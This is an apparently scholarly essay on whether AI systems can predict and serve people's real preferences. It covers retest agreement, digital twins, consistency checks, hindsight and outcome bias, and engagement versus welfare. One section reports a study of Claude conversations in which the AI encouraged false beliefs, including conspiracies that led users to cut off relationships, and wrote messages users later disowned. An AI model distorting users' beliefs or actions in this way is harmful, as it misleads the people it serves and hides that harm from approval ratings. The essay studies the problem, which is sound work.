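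In two sets of human ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Removing raters at random would also flip some close verdicts. But the inconsistency was biased in one direction, so collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't average it out. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that choice blindness also occurs in preference rating, where raters didn't notice that experimenters had swapped their preferences.

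### Which self should a forecast match?

Philosophers have raised a different problem, that some choices change the person who makes them. This would remain a problem even if people answered every question consistently. L. A. Paul's main example in *Transformative Experience* (2014) is having a first child. Paul argues that someone who has never been a parent can't know what it will be like for her, and having a child may change what she cares about most. She therefore can't find out what she prefers by imagining each future and comparing them. Paul suggests she can instead ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become.

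Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), asks how a person should decide if she expects her values to change. He proposes that she take a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. Suppose a larger company offers to buy the publishing house, which would let the owner write novels full time. Today she values running the firm at 10 and writing at 4. After a few years of writing, she would put them at 5 and 9. If her present self gets a weight of w and her later self gets the rest, keeping the firm is better when

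10w + 5(1 − w) > 4w + 9(1 − w),

which means when w is greater than 0.4. A forecast that she wants to keep the firm is right about her today and wrong about the novelist she might become. Her choice also affects which later self will exist, because if she keeps the firm she may never come to prefer writing.

Developers can make a forecast of an owner's preference testable by giving it a date, such as by predicting what she will choose on Friday. But if the decision will change her values, the date doesn't settle whether the system should serve the values she has before it or after it. Neither more data nor more honesty from her can determine how much weight each should get. This problem is limited to a few large decisions that could change who she is, and doesn't affect routine ones such as replacing accounting software.

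### Stability is a matter of degree

The experiments on bets and sounds also concern hard cases. Lichtenstein and Slovic matched the bets' average results, and an unpleasant noise has no market price. Nobody has to construct a preference for paying her authors on time over paying them late. People can also know where something ranks without having a price for it. In one of the experiments by Ariely and colleagues, participants ranked the sound among annoyances such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream. The anchor had changed how much money they wanted for hearing the sound but had no detectable effect on where they ranked it.

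So it is more useful to ask how settled a particular preference is. The simplest measure is retest agreement, or how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI answers and judged them again three days later. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74% when they had originally called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but the difference is in the direction we would expect if some preferences are more settled than others. The paper tests its models only on the stronger preferences.

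Retest agreement alone doesn't show that a preference is settled, because a person can repeat an answer that the method produced. Most of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students never priced a safer bet above the big-prize bet in its pair, so their prices were regular. Only comparing those prices with their choices revealed the problem. People may also repeat an answer because they remember giving it three days ago. If the owner favours Plan A whether she chooses between the plans, prices them or ranks them, and does so again a month later, it is hard to believe that the questions created her preference.

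Agreement between methods can also mislead if the person answering understands the question differently from the people asking it. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Such a rater may be consistent about something the developers didn't intend to measure.

A preference can be unsettled and still be worth predicting. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of situations has a weak preference for A, and it can be reasonable to train a system on it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this but distinguish it from cases where there is no preference, or where the answer depends on the wording or the order of the options. If the owner picks whichever plan comes first, she would choose each plan half the time when the order is shuffled, and a system shouldn't learn anything about accounting software from her answers.

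### Why a forecast can beat retest agreement

It is tempting to treat retest agreement as the highest score that a forecast can reach, since a system can hardly agree with a person more often than she agrees with herself. In fact, it can. Suppose someone has two options and picks her favourite 85% of the time, with each occasion independent of the others. She gives the same answer twice if she picks the favourite both times or the other option both times. The chance of that is

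0.85² + 0.15² = 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745.

A system that always forecasts her favourite will match 85% of her choices, which is the best possible score unless it can tell when she is about to depart from her usual choice. This is 10.5 points higher than her retest agreement because a retest compares two answers that both vary, while the system's forecast stays the same. The same applies to ratings on a scale. If a person's answers scatter in a bell curve around her average, a forecast of that average misses by about 30% less than another of her answers would.

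Many researchers divide a match rate by retest agreement and report the result as a share of human consistency. For this person, the best system would score 0.85 / 0.745, or 114%. A system that matched 74.5% of her choices would score 100%, although it could still improve to 85%.

Retest agreement doesn't even determine what the real ceiling is. Suppose another person always gives the same answer to 49% of the questions and in effect flips a coin for the other 51%. Her retest agreement is

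0.49 + 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.745,

the same as before, but no system can beat 74.5% on her choices. Half of her preferences are completely settled and the rest don't exist, while the first person has a moderate preference on every question. With only two answers to each question, we can't tell these people apart. Asking each question several more times would separate them, because the coin flipper's answers would either never vary or split about evenly. The 74% match rate in the lottery study could therefore be close to the limit or well below it.

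### Digital twins

The choice of yardstick has affected how people interpret one of the most ambitious attempts to predict individuals. A digital twin is a language model that uses information about a particular person to answer questions as they would. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. A language model then used each transcript to answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

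The model gave the person's own answer 69% of the time. People repeated their own answers 81% of the time two weeks later, so Park and colleagues reported the model's accuracy as 85% relative to that rate. On the same scale, a model that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71%. The two-hour interview clearly helped, but it raised accuracy by only 14 points.

Low starting points make the ratio even more flattering. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked 2,058 people more than 500 questions about their personalities, abilities, finances and choices. They held back the answers to 88 questions and built twins from the rest. On the held-back questions, the twins' accuracy was 71.7% and retest accuracy was 81.7%, a ratio of 88%. Random answers would have scored 59.2%, though, which is 72% of the retest figure. A more informative summary is how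 far the twins got from random answers toward retest accuracy:

(71.7 − 59.2) / (81.7 − 59.2) = 0.56.

Random answers score so well because the measure gives credit for near misses. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 gets 83%.

For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news story or apply for a job. They compared twins with models that had less information:

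| What the model knew | Accuracy | Average correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| General knowledge only | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The correlation measures how well the model predicts which people will give higher answers than others. It rose with more information but remained low. The extra answers did not significantly improve accuracy over demographics. As with the easy lottery pairs, most of the accuracy came from predicting how people generally answer.

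Despite these results, people's own consistency suggests that individuals do have preferences to predict. Toubia and colleagues asked participants whether they would take a vaccine that carries a 5% risk of death to avoid a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% refused, both at first and when asked again later, but only 4% of the twins did. The twins followed the odds more closely than the people did. The stable total doesn't rule out individuals changing their minds in both directions, but it does show that the twins misjudged the group.

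A 2026 update by Park and colleagues provides better evidence about individuals. It used Claude Opus 5.5 and gave it survey answers as well as interviews. For 200 participants, Claude gave the person's own answer 73% of the time, compared with 61% for a model that knew only demographics and 80% for the participants themselves when asked again two weeks later. Claude's answers also matched the person's more often than they matched those of a model that knew nothing about anyone. The twins in the 2025 study mostly used GPT-4.1, an older and much weaker model, but the questions were also different, so the improvement isn't all due to the model.

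The newer model still failed to predict decisions in games where participants divided real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, its forecasts missed by 0.29 on average, while guessing the group's average missed by 0.28. People's second decisions differed from their first by only 0.21, and the correlation between the two was 0.90. The participants played quite consistently, but the model couldn't infer how they would play from two hours of conversation and a long survey.

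Researchers may still need to ask people even when a digital twin scores well. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that benchmarks of this kind don't establish how much human measurement researchers could skip.

### Contradictions that expose an error

Developers can find some mistakes without asking the person anything. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave language models a written description of what someone wants and asked them to estimate what that person would pay. The researchers asked in two ways that should lead to the same answer.

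Suppose flight X costs $300 and flight Y costs $350. Asked about each separately, a model estimates that the traveller would pay at most $400 for X and $500 for Y. Y would then leave her better off by

(500 − 350) − (400 − 300) = $50.

When the model compares the flights directly, it should predict that she would be indifferent between them if Y cost $50 more. If it predicts instead that Y would have to be $20 cheaper, its two estimates of the same quantity are $70 apart, and at least one is wrong by $35 or more, whatever the true figure is. The estimates also favour different flights, so an assistant's booking would depend on how its developers phrased the question.

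Ford and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on flights, apartments and hotels. They asked each model every question 15 times and compared the average answers to reduce the effect of chance. Depending on the model, the two methods disagreed by more than chance would explain in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons. In 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, the methods clearly favoured opposite options. Even the set of values that best fit a model's answers differed from those answers by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels.

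The same reasoning works in other areas where nobody can look up the right answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations to equivalent positions, and that an AI judge granted bail only after they added a felony to the defendant's record. We can tell that something is wrong with these bail decisions without knowing who should get bail.

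A contradiction doesn't show which estimate is wrong, and a model can be badly mistaken without contradicting itself. If it predicted that every traveller values every flight at exactly $400, its answers could be perfectly consistent. Consistency is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is right, though a contradiction can be strong evidence that one is wrong.

The inference also assumes that the traveller has a single value for each flight. The gamblers in Las Vegas didn't seem to have one for each bet, and an accurate forecast of both their choices and their prices would have to be contradictory. Ford and colleagues used no human data, so they can't say whether the models' answers are more contradictory than people's, and they suggest putting the same questions to both. Contradictory estimates are a problem either way for an assistant that turns them into one value per flight and books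 the highest, because either the model has misjudged the traveller or she has no single value for each flight.

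## Does hindsight correct a judgment or change it?

Living with a choice for a year can create a preference, just as a question can create the preference it seems to measure. Suppose the owner of the publishing house chose Plan B, and a year later she says she should have chosen Plan A. She may have learned something about weekend migrations that she would have wanted to know before signing. Or she may be reacting to bad luck, misremembering what she expected, or judging by concerns she has picked up since. If she instead says she is glad she chose B, she may only have got used to it. A later rating is a better guide to what she wanted when it reflects facts she has learned, but it often reflects bias as well.

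### Judging the luck instead of the choice

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when chance determined the result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate decisions such as a physician's choice to operate on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Each student rated two versions, placed far apart in the list, one in which the man survived and one in which he died. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the decision averaged 0.85 when he survived and −0.05 when he died. Over seven such pairs of cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points.

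The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they showed the bias too. Four of the eight thought they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher. Other researchers repeated the experiment online with 692 people and also found the bias among those who said outcomes shouldn't count.

It is often sensible to learn from outcomes. A death might suggest that the physician overlooked something, and someone who doesn't know the odds can learn about them from results. Baron and Hershey ruled this out in another experiment by describing gambles that a fair roulette wheel would settle, with the odds stated. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Forty people rated his decision from −30 to 30:

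| His choice | What the wheel showed | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
| The gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |
| The $200 | The gamble would have won | 9.3 |
| The $200 | The gamble would have won nothing | 15.1 |

The owner doesn't know how Plan A would have gone, and the last two rows complicate the obvious remedy of telling her. She needs to know how A usually goes, because hearing about a single firm that used it and had a disastrous six months may make her feel better about B for no good reason.

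These people were judging strangers, and we can't assume they would judge their own decisions the same way. But if they do, collecting more ratings won't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose someone can have $100 for certain or a 30% chance of $1,000, and she prefers the gamble, which is worth $300 on average. If she calls it a mistake whenever she loses, she will regret it 70% of the time. A system that developers score on how rarely people regret their choices would learn to recommend the $100. Averaging over thousands of people wouldn't help, because most of them would also lose and regret the gamble. Averaging helps only if the ratings also reflect how much better $1,000 is than $100, as the utilities in the RLHS theory do.

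### Remembering a more predictable past

People also misjudge how predictable an outcome was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 article, had students read a short passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same passage with an extra sentence about how the war ended, which was different for each group. They then estimated the chances in the light of the passage:

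| Outcome | Estimate without the extra sentence | Estimate after reading that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The experiment also covered a near-riot in Atlanta and two therapy patients. In all 24 comparisons, people who read that an outcome had happened gave it a higher chance than people who hadn't, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Three of the four endings for each story were false, so people could find almost any ending fairly predictable. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending, but they still overestimated what they would have foreseen.

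Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three. One with 890 people found a bias of 0.60 standard deviations, and the other two failed.

Part of the shift could also be legitimate learning. Suppose a historian knows of four nearly identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. If they win a fifth, they have won three out of five, so 60% is a better estimate of their chances than 50%. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes an experiment by Groß and colleagues in which learning and bias occurred together. People who learned the true values of some objects remembered their own earlier guesses as closer to the truth than they had been. They also made better guesses about new objects.

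The owner could therefore get better at judging software projects while remembering less accurately what she used to think. If the weekend goes badly, she may decide that the danger was obvious and mark the system down for missing it, and she may also conclude that she would have seen it coming without help. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes this as a form of overconfidence, because people underestimate how much they had to learn. The simplest protection is to have her write down her estimate of the chance of a failed weekend before she signs, so nobody has to rely on her memory.

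### Coming to like what one chose

Hindsight can also make people too generous toward their own choices. In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm had people rate several items, choose between two they had rated similarly, and then rate the items again. They usually rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this spreading. Many explained it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with one's actions. Someone who has turned down a good item can feel better by deciding that it wasn't so good. If that happens often, the owner's later approval of Plan B is weak evidence that she was right to choose it, since she might have come to approve of Plan A just as much.

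Dozens of experiments repeated Brehm's result over the next 50 years. But Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the same result can appear even when nobody's preferences change, because ratings are noisy and choices reveal information that the ratings did not capture.

Suppose everyone in a group rates two posters 6 out of 10. In fact, half of them like the Monet at 7 and the Van Gogh at 5, and the other half feel the reverse, but small errors hid this in the first ratings. Each person now chooses a poster, and 75% choose the one they really like more. When they rate the posters again, their errors average out. The 75% rate their chosen poster 2 points above the rejected one, while the others rate theirs 2 points below it. On average, the chosen poster is ahead by

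0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−2) = 1 point.

The posters started level, so it looks as if choosing one made people like it more, but everyone's taste stayed the same.

Chen and Risen tried to prove that researchers will generally find spreading, a shift in ratings toward the chosen item, even if every preference is fixed. Suppose two items start d points apart, and the gap still averages d when people rate them again. People who choose the higher-rated item probably prefer it by more than d, and people who choose the lower-rated item probably prefer the other by less than d. The gap will therefore widen in the first group and narrow in the second, and researchers count both changes as spreading.

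Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem is false as stated, although it holds when the two items start with equal ratings. The weak point is the assumption that the gap will still average d. Suppose everyone likes the Monet by 1 point, and an experimenter picks out the people who happened to rate it 2 points higher. Their next ratings will be only 1 point apart on average. If 80% of them choose the Monet, the measured spreading is

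0.8 × (1 − 2) + 0.2 × (2 − 1) = −0.6,

so people would seem to like a poster less for having chosen it. Brehm's design can mislead in either direction. Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that researchers should abandon it, but they think the old results still carry some information, because the experiments so consistently found positive spreading.

Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice to separate the effects of choosing from what choices reveal. Half chose between their 7th and 9th prints before the second ranking, and half chose afterwards. Among students who had already chosen, the two prints moved 2.20 places in favour of the chosen one. Among those who hadn't, they moved 1.75 places in favour of the print the student later chose, which can't have been a reaction to choosing it. The difference between the groups was not significant. In a second study, 100 students knew they would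 receive the print they chose. The prints moved 1.94 places among those who had already chosen and 0.94 among those who hadn't, which suggests that choosing may have had some effect (p = .06).

Later research found clearer evidence that choosing changes preferences. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that used corrected designs, with 2,191 participants in total. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations, and there was no sign that unpublished failures explained it. In one type of corrected design, researchers mislead people about what they chose, sometimes with the card trick from the choice blindness experiments. The supposed choice then can't reflect their taste, but people still tend to rate the item they think they chose higher afterwards.

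The effect may not extend to every kind of choice. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) tested it with lotteries for real money. Participants first chose between a target lottery and one that was obviously better or obviously worse, so the pairing in effect decided whether they chose the target. When they then chose between the target and a new lottery, they picked the target about equally often whether they had previously chosen or rejected it. However, the first choice required no sacrifice, so participants had little to rationalise. The owner had to give up real advantages of Plan A to get Plan B, so the poster experiments are probably a better guide to her case.

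### Memory and adaptation

Memory can favour a chosen option even if the person's tastes stay the same. In *Misremembrance of Options Past*, Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000) had people choose between options that each had good and bad features, then tested their memory of which features belonged to which option. People tended to credit good features to the option they had chosen and bad ones to the one they had rejected. In *Memory Attributions for Choices* (2007), Henkel and Mather misled people about which option they had chosen, and the participants' memories favoured the option they believed they had chosen. The owner should therefore see both original proposals again before she gives her second rating.

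People also get used to their circumstances. In the classic study, *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman asked people to rate their present happiness from 0 to 5. The 22 lottery winners averaged 4.00, and 22 people who hadn't won averaged 3.82, a difference small enough to be chance. The 29 people paralysed in accidents averaged 2.96, clearly lower but still above the middle of the scale. The researchers had no ratings from before the wins and accidents, so the study can't show how much anyone's happiness had changed.

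Adaptation doesn't make a rating false, since the owner may no longer mind the new software. But her rating doesn't show that she chose well, because she might also have adapted to the other plan and been happier with it.

### Being glad and being right

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argues that later approval can be entirely reasonable and still fail to justify a choice. Suppose the parents of a deaf baby are considering cochlear implants, which would let the child hear. They might reason that they should decline, because their child will then grow up with a deaf identity and a life worth valuing, and the whole family will be glad of it. A teenager could argue the same way for having a baby now, since she will love the child and be glad she didn't wait.

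Harman can grant that both predictions are true and that the gladness will be reasonable. A mother who loves her child has good reason not to wish she had waited and had a different one. But her reason comes from her attachment to that particular child, who didn't exist when she was deciding. At that point she might have had much stronger reasons to wait. The argument doesn't depend on anyone being biased or misinformed, so more accurate hindsight ratings wouldn't answer it.

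The best reply is that future attitudes can still guide a choice if we consider all the futures on offer. If the teenager waits, she will probably love the child she has later and be glad she waited. Her gladness would support whichever choice she made, so it can't help her decide. The same comparison works for the owner's plans:

| If she gets Plan A | If she gets Plan B | What her later attitudes favour |
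|---|---|---|
| Glad she got it | Glad she got it | Neither |
| Glad she got it | Wishes she had A | A |
| Wishes she had B | Glad she got it | B |
| Wishes she had B | Wishes she had A | Neither |

No owner can try both plans and compare them, but the coin-flip trial described earlier could compare how many owners are glad of the plan they got, as well as the outcomes. If 85% of owners who got Plan A are glad of it and 80% of those who got Plan B are glad of theirs, the comparison slightly favours A, although B would look like a great success on its own.

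This reply justifies relying on hindsight only when people in both futures judge by similar standards. If Plan A made owners easier to please, they would say they were gladder even if the plan served their original aims no better. The reply therefore doesn't solve the problem of choices that change the person who makes them.

### Patients who later agree

Psychiatrists face a version of this problem when they admit people to hospital against their will. A common justification is that an acutely ill person may be unable to see that she needs treatment. If so, she should accept the decision once she recovers. Several research teams have used patients' later views to judge whether an admission was right.

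The largest of these studies followed patients in 11 European countries. Researchers interviewed 2,326 people within a week of their involuntary admission, then asked them later whether the admission had been right. Depending on the country, between 39% and 71% said it had after one month, and between 46% and 86% after three months. Earlier studies had found approval rates from 33% to 81%, which varied with the wording of the question and the time since admission.

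In a separate set of interviews, some patients said that they hadn't been able to recognise that they needed help, and that the hospital had kept them from further harm. If they are right, their later view corrects the earlier one, because they can again judge their own situation. But other patients thought that less coercive treatment would have been enough. Neither group can know what would have happened without the admission.

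The percentages are also less certain than they look. By three months, 713 of the original patients were no longer in the study, and those who resented their admission may have been less willing to stay. Some of those who approved may have only come to accept something they couldn't undo. A statement the patient wrote before she fell ill would help settle whether this was true of her. If she had asked for treatment in such a crisis, her later approval would be a return to values she already held and would be hard to attribute to the admission.

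These results don't justify overriding someone on the grounds that she will probably be grateful. Even in the country with the highest approval, about one patient in seven did not say the admission was right.

### When the missing fact never arrives

People can't use hindsight to correct a mistake they never discover. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found evidence of this in more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to look for conversations in which the AI could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions, and for signs that it had done so.

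Users who had adopted false beliefs that the AI encouraged gave a thumbs-up more often than users in general. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, some users had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies and then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of those beliefs. Most still held the beliefs, and some thanked the AI for opening their eyes. They had lived through some of the consequences, but a person who believes in a conspiracy can take a lost friendship as further proof of it.

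Approval was well below the baseline when users had acted against their own values or accepted moral judgments that weren't really theirs. In typical cases from the larger sample, people sent a partner or relative a message the AI had written, then told the AI that they regretted it or that "it wasn't me".

The comparison can't establish that people notice when an AI leads them away from their values but not when it leads them away from the facts. The classifier often recognised violations of values by the user's own regret. People who say they regret following the AI's advice will tend to give it a thumbs-down, so the low approval is partly a result of how the classifier identified these violations.

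Suppose 100 people send messages that don't reflect their values. Forty regret it and say so, and 8 of them give a thumbs-up. The other 60 never think about it again, and 48 of them give a thumbs-up. Overall approval is 56%, but approval is only 20% among the people found by a classifier that detects voiced regret. The real gap could be larger or smaller, since nobody knows how many people had such experiences without mentioning them.

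The data have other limits. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to a whole conversation, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't see how the same person would have rated a better answer. The distortions were also rare. In the larger sample, 0.048% of conversations showed signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% showed signs that a user had acted against her values. Both figures are probably too low, because people who discover a mistake days later may not return to the same conversation to report it.

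The finding about false beliefs doesn't depend on regret, and it is more worrying for anyone who wants to use later ratings as a check. A developer who asked these users again a month later might get the same high approval.

### Separating new facts from new values

A later rating is most trustworthy when the person has learned the relevant facts, knows what the alternative would have brought, and still judges by the values she had when she chose. Few real cases meet all of these conditions:

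| Case | Has learned the facts | Knows the alternative | Judges by the same values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shopper finds that her television lacks 8K | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| A patient approves of her admission after recovering | Partly | No | Perhaps |
| A user still believes a conspiracy the AI encouraged | No | No | Perhaps |
| A mother is glad she had a child at 15 | Yes | No | No |

Developers can improve the odds by giving the owner the payment records and the results of similar firms that used Plan A. The condition about values is harder to check, because she may say "I should have chosen A" whether she has learned something or her values have changed.

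Her written record can help to tell these apart. Suppose she put a weight of 0.7 on paying authors on time and 0.3 on the contentment of the accounts staff. When she signed, she expected Plan A to improve payments by 0.2 standard deviations compared with B, and to lower contentment by 0.6. The advantage of A was then

0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.04,

so B was slightly better by her own standards. A year later, results from other firms show that A improves payments by 0.4. With her original weights, the advantage of A becomes

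0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.10.

Hindsight has corrected her judgment, and a system that forecast she would want A if she knew the facts was right. But suppose the results are just what she expected, and she has raised her weight on payments to 0.9. The advantage of A is then

0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.12.

She again says she should have chosen A, with slightly more conviction, but this shows only what she wants now. B was still the better plan by the values she had when she signed.

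We can't always separate the two changes. If Plan B left her authors unpaid for two weeks and one of them missed his rent, she might care more about prompt payment afterward. The greater weight she gives it might be a reaction to one upsetting case, but it might also be the weight she would have given it at the start if she had understood what a late payment can do to someone.

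## Do real stakes show what people want or only what they do?

When the owner looks back after a year, it is hard to separate what she has learned from how she has changed. Her signature on the contract avoids that problem because it is dated and later events can't change it. With the firm's money at risk, she also had good reason not to sign carelessly or just to please a consultant. But people sign contracts they have misunderstood, and they spend time and money in ways they wish they didn't. An incentivized choice is direct evidence of what someone does, but inferring what she wants from it takes further assumptions.

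One assumption is that she knew the relevant facts. Higher stakes won't make her ask about late payments to authors if that risk has never occurred to her. She must also be able to control herself and understand the choice in front of her, and researchers have studied both in some detail.

### One more video

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask what a well-meaning online platform can learn from how long people stay. A longer session may not mean a happier user, even though the viewer chose to give up time that could have gone to something else. They compare a platform that treats long sessions as a sign of happiness to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of potato chips because the guests keep emptying it, when some of the guests may want the bowl taken away.

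Their model divides a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it, while system 2 looks ahead. A session works like this:

1. System 2 opens the app only if it expects the visit as a whole to be worthwhile.
2. While system 2 is interested, each item is worth v to it on average. The time would have been worth W elsewhere, so the net gain per item is v − W.
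3. After each item, there is a chance q that system 2 is still interested. Otherwise it has had enough, and any further items are worth nothing to it.
4. Each item also has a chance p of tempting system 1, in which case the user moves on to the next one automatically. System 2 can close the app only when system 1 isn't tempted.

The session therefore has two phases. The first lasts as long as system 2 is interested, which is 1 / (1 − q) items on average. The second lasts until an item fails to tempt system 1. It averages p / (1 − p) items, and each of them costs the user W and gives her nothing. Adding the phases together gives

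expected session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p).

If expected welfare would be negative, system 2 never opens the app, and both figures are zero.

Suppose W is 1 and v is 1.5, and a platform that starts with no tempting content tries two different changes:

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
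| Holds her interest longer | 6/7 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Tempts her more | 0.8 | 2/3 | 7 | 0.5 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from five items to seven. The first makes the user better off by 1 and the second makes her worse off by 2, but a platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the content more tempting, its engagement figures will keep improving until the average session reaches 7.5 items, where p is 5/7 and her welfare is zero. Beyond that point she stops using the app.

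More tempting content may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always worse. Suppose v = 1.5 + 0.8p. Welfare then climbs from 2.5 to 3.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, but falls to zero when p reaches about 0.86. Session length increases throughout, so it is a good guide to welfare only at first.

Higher stakes don't solve the problem in this model, because they affect whether the user opens the app but not how long she keeps watching. System 1 ignores the value of her time, W, so W has no effect on session length. If her time became 5% more valuable, she would still open the more tempting version of the app and still watch seven items on average, but her welfare would drop from 0.5 to 0.15. She would stay away only if W rose above about 1.07. Anyone scoring a preference prediction therefore has reason to give more weight to choices people make in advance than to choices they make while tempted.

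The model assumes that system 2's preferences are the user's real ones, which people could dispute. Someone who planned to go to bed early but had a wonderful time watching videos might decide the plan was the mistake. The model also assumes that system 2 accurately predicts how a visit to an app will go. If it doesn't, the user might keep opening an app that leaves her worse off.

### Limits people set for themselves

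*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) summarises an experiment on self-control with about 2,000 American adults. The researchers let some participants set limits on their own future screen time. Someone who always used her phone exactly as much as she wanted would not need a limit, but the team's original paper (2021) reported that offering limits substantially reduced use. Temporarily paying participants to use social media less also reduced their use after the payments ended, which suggests that the use was partly habit.

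The participants paid too little attention to how habits form and were partly unaware of their own self-control problems, so the accurate planner in the Kleinberg model is an idealisation. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure depends on their economic model and on giving the limit a person sets priority over her later wish to exceed it. If it is roughly right, a system that learns someone's tastes from her screen time will count a lot of use she would rather avoid as evidence of what she likes.

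Another way to test whether people's use of a product reflects what they want is to pay them to stop using it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Those who deactivated it reported somewhat higher well-being, and afterwards they valued Facebook less than people who had stayed. They may have found life without it better than they expected, or a habit may have faded. The break may also have changed their tastes, in which case their original valuation was right when they gave it.

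Later experiments found smaller benefits from leaving social media than its critics might expect. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) compared people who left one of the platforms for the six weeks before the 2020 US election with people who left for only the first of those weeks. A combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Facebook effect would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. Someone who uses Facebook for news of her friends could know about this effect and still reasonably decide to keep using it.

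Informed people in full control of themselves can also choose something they wish didn't exist. In a study summarised by Brookings (2026), Bursztyn and colleagues asked US college students how much they valued four weeks of TikTok. Users valued it at $55 on average if everyone else stayed on the platform, but would have paid an average of $24 for the whole campus to leave together. When students who didn't use TikTok were included, that average rose to $43.

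A student might pay to keep TikTok and still prefer that it disappeared, because if she quit alone, she would miss what everyone else is talking about. A system that predicted either preference could therefore be right. Her choice to keep the app can confirm only the first prediction, since nobody offered her the option of making TikTok disappear for everyone.

### Misunderstanding the procedure

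A choice is also hard to interpret if the person misunderstands how her answer affects the outcome. This is a particular risk with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, where a random draw sets the price and people do best by stating their true value. Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, tested the procedure with a card whose value was known, because participants could exchange it for $2. Participants stated the lowest price at which they would sell the card. The right answer was $2, but many gave another. Their mistakes were consistent with expecting to receive the price they asked for, as in an ordinary sale.

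Suppose the random price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $4. If a participant thinks she will receive her own asking price, a, she expects to gain

(a − 2)(4 − a) / 4

by selling instead of cashing in the card, which is highest when she asks for $3. In fact she receives the random price, so her expected gain is

0.5 − (a − 2)² / 8.

Asking for $3 earns her 37.5 cents on average, compared with 50 cents for asking for $2. She doesn't know about this penalty, so it can't correct her answer. If we scored forecasts against her asking price, a system that correctly valued the card at $2 would be off by a dollar, while one that forecast $3 would get a perfect score.

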